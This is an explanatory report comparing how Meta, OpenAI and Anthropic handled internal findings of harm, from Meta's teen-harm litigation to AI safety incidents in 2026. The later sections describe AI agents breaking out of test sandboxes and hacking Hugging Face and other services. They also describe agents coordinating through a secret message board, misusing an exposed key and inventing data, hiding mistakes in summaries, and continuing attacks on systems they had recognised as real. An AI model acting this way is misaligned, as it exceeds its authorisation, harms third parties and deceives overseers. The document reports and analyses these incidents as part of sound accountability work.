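In Project Mercury, which reports date to 2019 or 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey company Nielsen to study how Facebook affected people by asking some of them to stop using it. Those who stopped for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison" (judging oneself against other people), according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The article does not give the number of participants or the size of the improvement.

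The results became public in November 2025 in a court filing by lawyers for American school districts that were suing Meta and other platforms. The plaintiffs allege that Meta ended the work because it disliked the results, which it dismissed internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that Meta would look like tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves".

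Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the research because the method did not work. According to his account in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), Mercury was a pilot for a larger study, meant to test whether the researchers could overcome expectation effects. He said they could not, and that the pilot showed only that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped".

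An expectation effect is a change that happens, or that people report, because they expect it. In a drug trial like Merck's, patients on the placebo expect as much as patients on the drug, so comparing the two groups cancels the effect out. A study of quitting Facebook cannot use a placebo, because people know whether they have stopped using it. Suppose those who quit rate their anxiety 0.5 points lower on a ten-point scale. If the belief that quitting is healthy accounts for 0.3 points, Facebook itself accounts for only 0.2, and researchers cannot separate the two from the ratings alone.

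The plaintiffs and Meta may be describing the same decision. Bad publicity about Facebook would lead people to expect to feel better without it, so a scientist could reasonably have called the results tainted by the media narrative, but an executive looking for an excuse could also have said this.

Meta's explanation is plausible, but it does not rule out a real effect. The company could have asked people beforehand what they expected and checked whether those who expected no benefit also felt better. It could also have published the pilot with a warning about its limits. Stone said the result matched those of public studies in which people gave up social media, which makes not publishing it less damaging to science. The tobacco companies' expert Peter Rowell made much the same argument about DeNoble's rats.

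The plaintiffs also say Meta lied when it told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury is weak evidence for this claim because it tested Facebook, not Instagram, and the published quotations refer to "people", not girls. When the filing became public, Meta was asking the court to strike the underlying documents, so outsiders could not check the quotations in context.

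### Legal advice to researchers

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied the allegations.

The following month a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled on legal advice about other research at Meta. The District of Columbia was suing Meta under the District's consumer protection law. Meta had handed over four documents in discovery, then demanded them back as privileged. The documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced the consolidated federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health.

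Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents privately. In the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, she described researchers passing on advice from Meta's lawyers:

- Two documents concerned removing passages that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them.
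- One concerned blocking or redesigning research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits.
- One concerned changes to a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

Williams rejected two of the District's arguments, including a claim that Meta had given up its privilege by publicly denying that it suppressed research. But she applied the crime-fraud exception, finding probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability. She noted that she was not deciding whether it had done so. Meta called the discussions "routine, appropriate", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

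Two California courts then reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents. On 12 January 2026 Peter Kang, the magistrate judge handling discovery in the federal lawsuits, ruled that the exception did not apply. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his reasoning at length from a version of the ruling dated 5 June. Kang asked whether anyone had destroyed evidence or altered it irreversibly. Three of the documents concerned a study called MYST. In two of them, employees discussed changing the study's proposal but eventually left the wording alone. Lawyers' suggestions did lead to changes in the slides for executives, but Meta had kept the earlier drafts. Kang ordered Meta to produce those drafts so that the plaintiffs could compare the versions. If the drafts did not exist, the plaintiffs could argue for the exception again.

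Three days later a Los Angeles court also refused to apply the exception. It held that a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, or on whether to publish findings, stays privileged as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

Meta asked the District's appeals court to overturn Williams's orders. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) supported the company, arguing that lawyers routinely help clients reduce legal risk and correct careless wording. This can be legitimate. For example, a lawyer who insisted on adding "who already had body image issues" to the slide about "one in three teen girls" would have made it more accurate. Removing a true passage because an investigator might use it is harder to defend.

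The appeals court refused Meta's request on 16 July 2026. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court's test, under which Meta could win only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the finding against it. The court therefore left the orders in place without having to decide whether Williams or the California judges were right.

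Under the California approach, plaintiffs can see what a study looked like before and after a lawyer intervened, but not the lawyer's advice, which is privileged. If a lawyer persuades a company not to begin a study, plaintiffs have no drafts to compare and still cannot see the advice.

### The verdicts and the settlement of 2026

Juries found against Meta in two cases in 2026. In one of them, in New Mexico, a judge also ruled against the company in a second phase. A third case, by far the largest, ended in a settlement.

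| Case | Who decided | Finding | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, 24 March | Jury | Meta made false or misleading statements and exploited children's inexperience | $375 million |
| Los Angeles, 25 March | Jury | Meta and YouTube were negligent in design and failed to warn users | $6 million, 70 per cent of it from Meta |
| New Mexico, second phase, August | Judge | Meta created a public nuisance | $567 million |
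| States' lawsuit, 26 August | Settled during trial | None; Meta denied wrongdoing | Up to $17.1 billion |

The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as K.G.M., said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and blamed them for her depression and suicidal thoughts. Meta replied that her difficulties began before she used social media and were caused by family problems. Her lawyer cited Project Myst, apparently the study in the privilege dispute. According to the University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026), he said it had found that children who had been through adverse experiences were the most likely to become addicted to Instagram. Meta and Google have both appealed.

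The New Mexico jury's verdict centred on child sexual exploitation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Meta's $17 billion child-safety settlement is the biggest tech payout ever*, reports that jurors found Meta had wilfully broken the state's consumer protection law by concealing what it knew. This finding was not about the Instagram surveys or Project Mercury.

Courts also never decided the states' accusation that Meta had designed its apps to addict children and hidden the danger. Twenty-nine states sued in 2023, and Meta settled in the second week of the trial, while Mosseri was testifying. The settlement covers 47 states. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), a statement by a privacy campaign group, points out that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages.

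Meta put the settlement's total at $18 billion. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) suggests that the higher figure includes a large award for Texas. Meta will pay about $12.7 billion of the $18 billion in guaranteed annual payments over ten years. The states get the other $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar restrictions and together pay a matching sum.

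For users under 18, Meta agreed to:

- limit Facebook and Instagram to a combined two hours a day unless a parent agrees to more
- block both apps by default from midnight to 6 a.m.
- mute most notifications during school hours
- hide like counts by default

An independent auditor will check compliance each year for five years. If TikTok and YouTube join, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

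The settlement still needed court approval when the parties announced it on 26 August. It leaves in place thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts. EPIC complained that many of the terms repeat what state laws already require or what Meta already claims to offer. It also objected that Meta can still use data about teenagers' behaviour to keep them on its apps.

The guaranteed payments average $1.27 billion a year, about 2 per cent of Meta's 2025 profit. The time limits may cost the company more, because they restrict how long teenagers can see advertisements.

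### Whether lawsuits discourage research

Companies could learn from these cases either to act on their research or to stop doing it. Suppose a platform suspects that one of its features harms teenagers, and removing the feature would cost $3 billion in lost advertising. If it keeps the feature and never investigates, it expects to pay $1 billion in lawsuits. If it confirms the harm and keeps the feature, it expects to pay $2.5 billion, because plaintiffs can use its study against it. The platform would therefore lose the least money by not investigating.

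Doubling the penalty for sitting on a study to $5 billion would not change this, because a company that never investigates doesn't pay it. The company would have reason to investigate and remove the feature only if ignorance cost it more than $3 billion. Negligence law can help, since a company may be liable for dangers it should have known about, even if it didn't. But what a company should have known is harder to prove without internal studies.

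The four documents are the best evidence that lawsuits affected Meta's research. Judge Williams read them as showing that lawyers tried to block or redesign a study because of the legal risk. Philip Morris's lawyers had similarly advised against experiments on nicotine tolerance. Kang saw only discussion of a redesign, and MYST went ahead. The documents are therefore evidence of pressure on particular studies, but they don't show that Meta gave up studying harm.

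The settlement moves some of this research to a new, independent foundation, which will study teenagers' well-being using data from Meta users who consent. If the foundation controls its own publications, it could share a result like Mercury's with other scientists whether or not Meta trusted the method. But it will still depend on volunteers, and the teenagers who use Instagram most may be the least willing to share their data.

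## OpenAI's handling of findings about its own models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has itself announced several unwelcome findings about its models, sometimes within days, whereas the public learned of Meta's Instagram surveys from documents a former employee had copied. Outsiders know about OpenAI's findings mainly from its posts and journalists' sources, and very little from legal discovery, so they know much less about who argued for what inside OpenAI than inside Philip Morris.

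### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Before the release, some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. In its account of 2 May, the company called this the wrong decision and admitted that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

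The trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people give a thumbs-up to 60 per cent of flattering answers and 50 per cent of frank ones, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering. The flattery then looks like an improvement in a trial that measures whether users like the new version. The testers were judging something the ratings did not measure.

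OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin" but welcomed the later, longer account, which he compared to the reports engineers write after a system fails (Willison, 2025). OpenAI concluded that it should test a model's personality as it would any safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025).

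Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and many had noticed the flattery, so OpenAI could not have hidden it. OpenAI also disclosed the testers' doubts, which it could have kept private and which a lawyer worried about lawsuits might well have advised it to withhold.

### Users in distress

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious mental distress. It had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and changed the model's answers. The table combines these estimates with results from OpenAI's automated tests, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* and Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The numbers of people are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users.

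| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People per week | Acceptable answers, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI warned that the estimates were rough and that the groups overlapped. Because these signs are so rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimates. If only 2 users in 10,000 showed signs of psychosis and the detection method wrongly flagged another 5, it would report the published figure of 7 in 10,000, but most of the people it counted would show no such signs. The method could also miss people who hide their symptoms.

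The figures also cannot show whether ChatGPT makes anyone ill. Some of its 800 million users would have psychosis whether or not they used it. Facebook's surveys had a similar weakness, although Facebook at least asked people whether they thought Instagram was responsible.

The test scores are more damaging. In test conversations where a user showed signs of psychosis or mania, the earlier GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, gave answers that were unacceptable by the company's own standard nearly three-quarters of the time. Because test conversations may not resemble ordinary ones, OpenAI separately estimated the change in real use. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports an estimated reduction of 65 to 80 per cent in unacceptable answers.

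OpenAI was under pressure to show progress. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* noted that a family was suing the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged a teenager's suicide. OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to reduce emotional dependence, because people who feel attached to a chatbot keep using it. According to The Decoder, a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 had described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT.

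OpenAI measured the problem, changed the model and published the results, including the earlier version's poor ones. But it disclosed the problem and the fix together, so readers could not tell how long it had known about the problem before it had a fix.

### The dispute over economic research

OpenAI also employs economists to study how AI affects work and the economy. In December 2025 the magazine Wired reported that the company had become reluctant to publish research on economic harm. Four people told Wired that at least two members of the team had left partly because of this, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

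One of the two, Tom Cunningham, had left in September after concluding that it had become difficult to publish good research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reported that his farewell message described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. He declined to comment to Wired, so his views are public only through other people's accounts of that internal message. Miles Brundage said he left OpenAI in 2024 partly to have more freedom to publish, though in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* he still called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work.

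Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered Cunningham's message with a memo to staff. According to Futurism's *Closed Book*, he argued that because OpenAI was releasing AI as well as studying it, the company should build solutions to hard problems and not only publish about them.

In April 2026 a more specific accusation followed, that OpenAI had dropped particular studies. It comes from an article by Jasmine Sun in the New York Times. Saunders, in *What OpenAI Stopped Studying*, summarises her reporting. Several anonymous sources told Sun that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's lobbying, had killed or sidelined research on five subjects:

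- AI's effects on the environment
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the gap between urban and rural use
- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." By Saunders's account, Lehane did not deny that OpenAI had given some kinds of research a lower priority. The anonymous sources described a blunter rule, under which the company would not release anything about a problem "until we have a solution for it".

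The two versions involve different decisions, though Saunders treats them as much the same policy because either way OpenAI chooses which problems the public hears about. OpenAI withheld results if researchers had finished the studies, but if Lehane stopped them early, there are no results to hide and the complaint is that the company chose not to look. Saunders thinks Sun's reporting suggests that OpenAI produced economic forecasts, but he acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows what any of the five studies would have found. He also concedes that long-run forecasting about such a new technology may be premature, but that objection does not apply to counting how many men and women use ChatGPT.

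A policy of publishing only problems that have solutions would have kept Exxon's climate projections out of the journals in the 1980s, because Exxon had no solution to global warming. Other people can often work on a problem that a company cannot solve. For example, legislators setting rules for data centres could use figures on OpenAI's electricity and water use even if the company had no plan to reduce either.

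### The agents that left their test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were running as agents, which use computer tools to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet, but they escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

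According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI's staff learned that the company was responsible for the breach when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that it had already done so. OpenAI announced its part in the breach on 21 July and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August (OpenAI, 2026).

The report was critical of OpenAI. According to CyberScoop, the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research systems in May, more than two months earlier, and the company judged that its training of the models had failed as much as its security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as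 unsafe, but it had not been using them on its most dangerous experiments.

On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two external evaluators (outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims), published a 91-page review that described how the agents had coordinated the attack through a secret message board. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

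Many of the key events happened in that week, so the limit was reasonable for studying how the agents behaved. But the warnings had begun in May, and outsiders depend on OpenAI's own report to learn what its staff knew in the two months before the breach and why they did not act. The company's admissions make the report more believable, since a company has little reason to invent failures.

OpenAI was slower to report other incidents, and others reported some of them first. In early September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials had known and decided not to disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. DuPont had defended its silence about the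 cord-blood result similarly. The argument is weak in both cases because each involved a new kind of victim, which is new information. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages, only after others had reported it.

On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases and a set of rules for disclosing such behaviour. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates when OpenAI discovered some of the cases, which show how long it took to publish them.

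| Incident | OpenAI learned of it | The public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | July 2026 | 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Takeover of a German wiki | Before September 2026 | Early September, from Reuters |
| Unauthorised use of an exposed access key, followed by invented data | 25 May 2026 | 16 September, 114 days later |
| Models hiding mistakes in their own summaries | 9 July 2026 | 16 September, 69 days later |
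| A model adding unrelated instructions to its summaries | 9 August 2026 | 16 September, 38 days later |

OpenAI disclosed the worst incident fastest, but it had little choice because Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in. The three cases with the longest known delays happened largely inside OpenAI's own tests, where outsiders were unlikely to notice them.

Under the new rules, any employee can flag a case, and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. That is faster than the EPA's 30 days for chemical hazards. But complex cases can take longer, especially if they involve other organisations, and those are the cases where outsiders most need a quick warning. OpenAI also sets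 the rules and decides what counts as a case. It said the first six cases were not a full list and did not show how often such behaviour occurs.

OpenAI now publishes these reports even when it has not fully fixed the behaviour. A few months earlier, its economists had reportedly faced the opposite rule. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company wants other developers to adopt similar standards. Several of those developers had also disclosed incidents months late.

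### The pauses and the model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published policy on which findings should trigger which safeguards or delays, sets two levels of danger. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

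On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on a new model called Astra because it might be rated Critical in cybersecurity under the company's framework. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the White House about the delay. The framework worked better than DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" turned up, because OpenAI had written down in advance what a Critical finding would require. In both cases, though, the company itself judged whether the evidence met the threshold.

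On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI now wanted stronger evidence throughout training that a model was behaving as intended. Much of the work on Astra also remained paused until it met new security standards, and OpenAI prioritized moving safety research to those standards.

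The new defences failed within weeks. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and contact another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, teams of agents that OpenAI set to attack its defences found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut its most advanced models off from the internet during training.

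OpenAI reported that its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The day before, METR and Redwood had published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had restarted on 1 October, and the public heard about it on 23 October.

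OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, while the September pause was still in force. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend), including on honesty. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026).

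In April 2025 OpenAI had let favourable usage data override its testers' doubts. This time it accepted its researchers' findings and gave up a release while competing closely with Anthropic and preparing to raise money. Two months of incidents had made another failure much more damaging, so outside scrutiny may have influenced the decision as much as the test results did.

The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development, as InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported. In response to those ratings, OpenAI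 increased monitoring and tightened its filters. It evidently thinks it can manage a dangerous ability in a public product, provided the model stays within its instructions and the safeguards hold.

The next day OpenAI set out its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and accepts that this will slow releases. It has also built a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies doubted whether they could safely release their newest models. OpenAI answered that its new requirements could slow releases, according to International Business Times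 UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

### Which findings led to action

OpenAI acted on findings about how particular models behaved. It withdrew the flattering update, retrained GPT-5 to answer people in distress, stopped training when agents escaped, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In each case, its engineers could address the fault, and the company could present the finding together with a response.

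Public exposure hurried some of these decisions but cannot explain all of them. Users had complained about the flattery, and Hugging Face had noticed the break-in, but no customer had ever used GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could have released that model and waited to see whether anyone objected.

The disputes were mostly about what to tell the public. OpenAI and its critics disagreed over whether it should have disclosed the German wiki episode, and its economists complained that they could not publish. Retraining a model does not resolve questions about AI's effects on jobs or electricity use, and studying those effects may mainly help people who want to regulate or tax the company. OpenAI's leaders therefore had less to gain from that research than from a test that found a fault in a model. The evidence on whether they suppressed results or only declined to pay for some studies comes from anonymous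 sources, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen the five studies.

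## Anthropic's and Google's handling of findings about their own models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card with each major release, reporting tests of the model's abilities, behaviour and risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents, wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5* that the card for that model ran to 150 pages, while Google had given only a brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. He complained that both companies mentioned informative tests without giving the results.

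### What outsiders can check in a system card

The card for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September 2026, includes a section by METR, one of the external evaluators that reviewed OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Faster research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has built safeguards against them.

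METR had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks. One was a version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

Anthropic did not pay METR for this work, but it did have a form of sponsor review. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text, though it could presumably have refused. Anthropic could therefore edit the text, whereas DuPont could only comment on Kehoe's manuscripts. METR did not check whether Anthropic was following its own policies or whether the model behaved as its developers intended, so METR's section of the card is not evidence on either point.

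Outsiders can repeat some tests on a released model, but not the tests of its most dangerous skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A researcher would need access to Mythos to find out what the model can do without these extra safeguards.

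### Three break-ins during tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The first break-in was in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

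- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but it continued the attack.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
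- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI announced its own on 21 July. On 23 July it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic's public announcement came just over a week after OpenAI's. Anthropic took at least three months to find the first break-in and six days to publish its findings. Only six runs, or about one in 23,500, had reached real organisations, which makes the delay in finding them easier to understand. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

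The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. It could have warned them privately and said nothing in public.

Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the open internet connection, which was a human mistake, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a system it had recognised as real. Anthropic also noted that only its newest model had stopped, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. It promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing an independent review with METR.

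Anthropic also paused some training. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) mentions a temporary halt, and Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This pause was narrower than OpenAI's in September.

### The pledge to pause

Five months before the disclosure, Anthropic had withdrawn a much larger promise. The first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company in 2023 to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

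Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors went ahead. If three developers are a few months apart and the most careful one stops for a year, a developer with weaker safeguards will still build the dangerous model, and the careful one will have less influence over what happens next. The argument is reasonable if the rivals are that close and that much less careful. But each developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

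Chris Painter of METR told Time he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Other critics thought Anthropic was making a habit of loosening its commitments. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without fully defining the fourth, even though it had promised in 2023 to do so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said Anthropic had since defined the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. The company had not defined the detailed warning signs it had also promised.

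After the February rewrite, Anthropic also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model previously had only to give significant help to meet the threshold, but now it had to substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic had described this change as a clarification in the system card but as a revision in the policy itself.

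Anthropic publishes past versions of its policy, so critics can find the changes. But it is hard to hold a company to a threshold that it can rewrite as its models approach it. By contrast, three senators could still confront DuPont with its CFC promise 13 years later. Anthropic's pauses in the summer of 2026 show that it will sometimes stop work without having pledged to, though they cost far less than holding back a model would have.

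### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down. Anthropic committed on its own to only one of his proposals, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that outsiders can examine the material and publish reasoned conclusions.

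CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted information.

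METR is not allowed to see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. Excluding privileged information may be an important gap, given how lawyers intervened in research at Philip Morris and Meta. If a lawyer advised Anthropic against a study, METR would have no right to see the advice.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also at an early stage of its work with Anthropic. So Anthropic has carried out its commitment with one evaluator and begun to do so with two others. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and one that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism.

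### What METR could and could not publish

METR's longest study of Anthropic so far came out on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded evaluators, but it had similar rules on redaction. METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's researchers thought AI itself caused much of the increase.

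METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could also serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster".

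This is a better reason than Philip Morris had for withholding DeNoble's paper, because publishing how to speed up AI research could increase the danger. But the same details are also trade secrets, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic removed a given passage for safety or for profit.

METR also read the private version of the August risk report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

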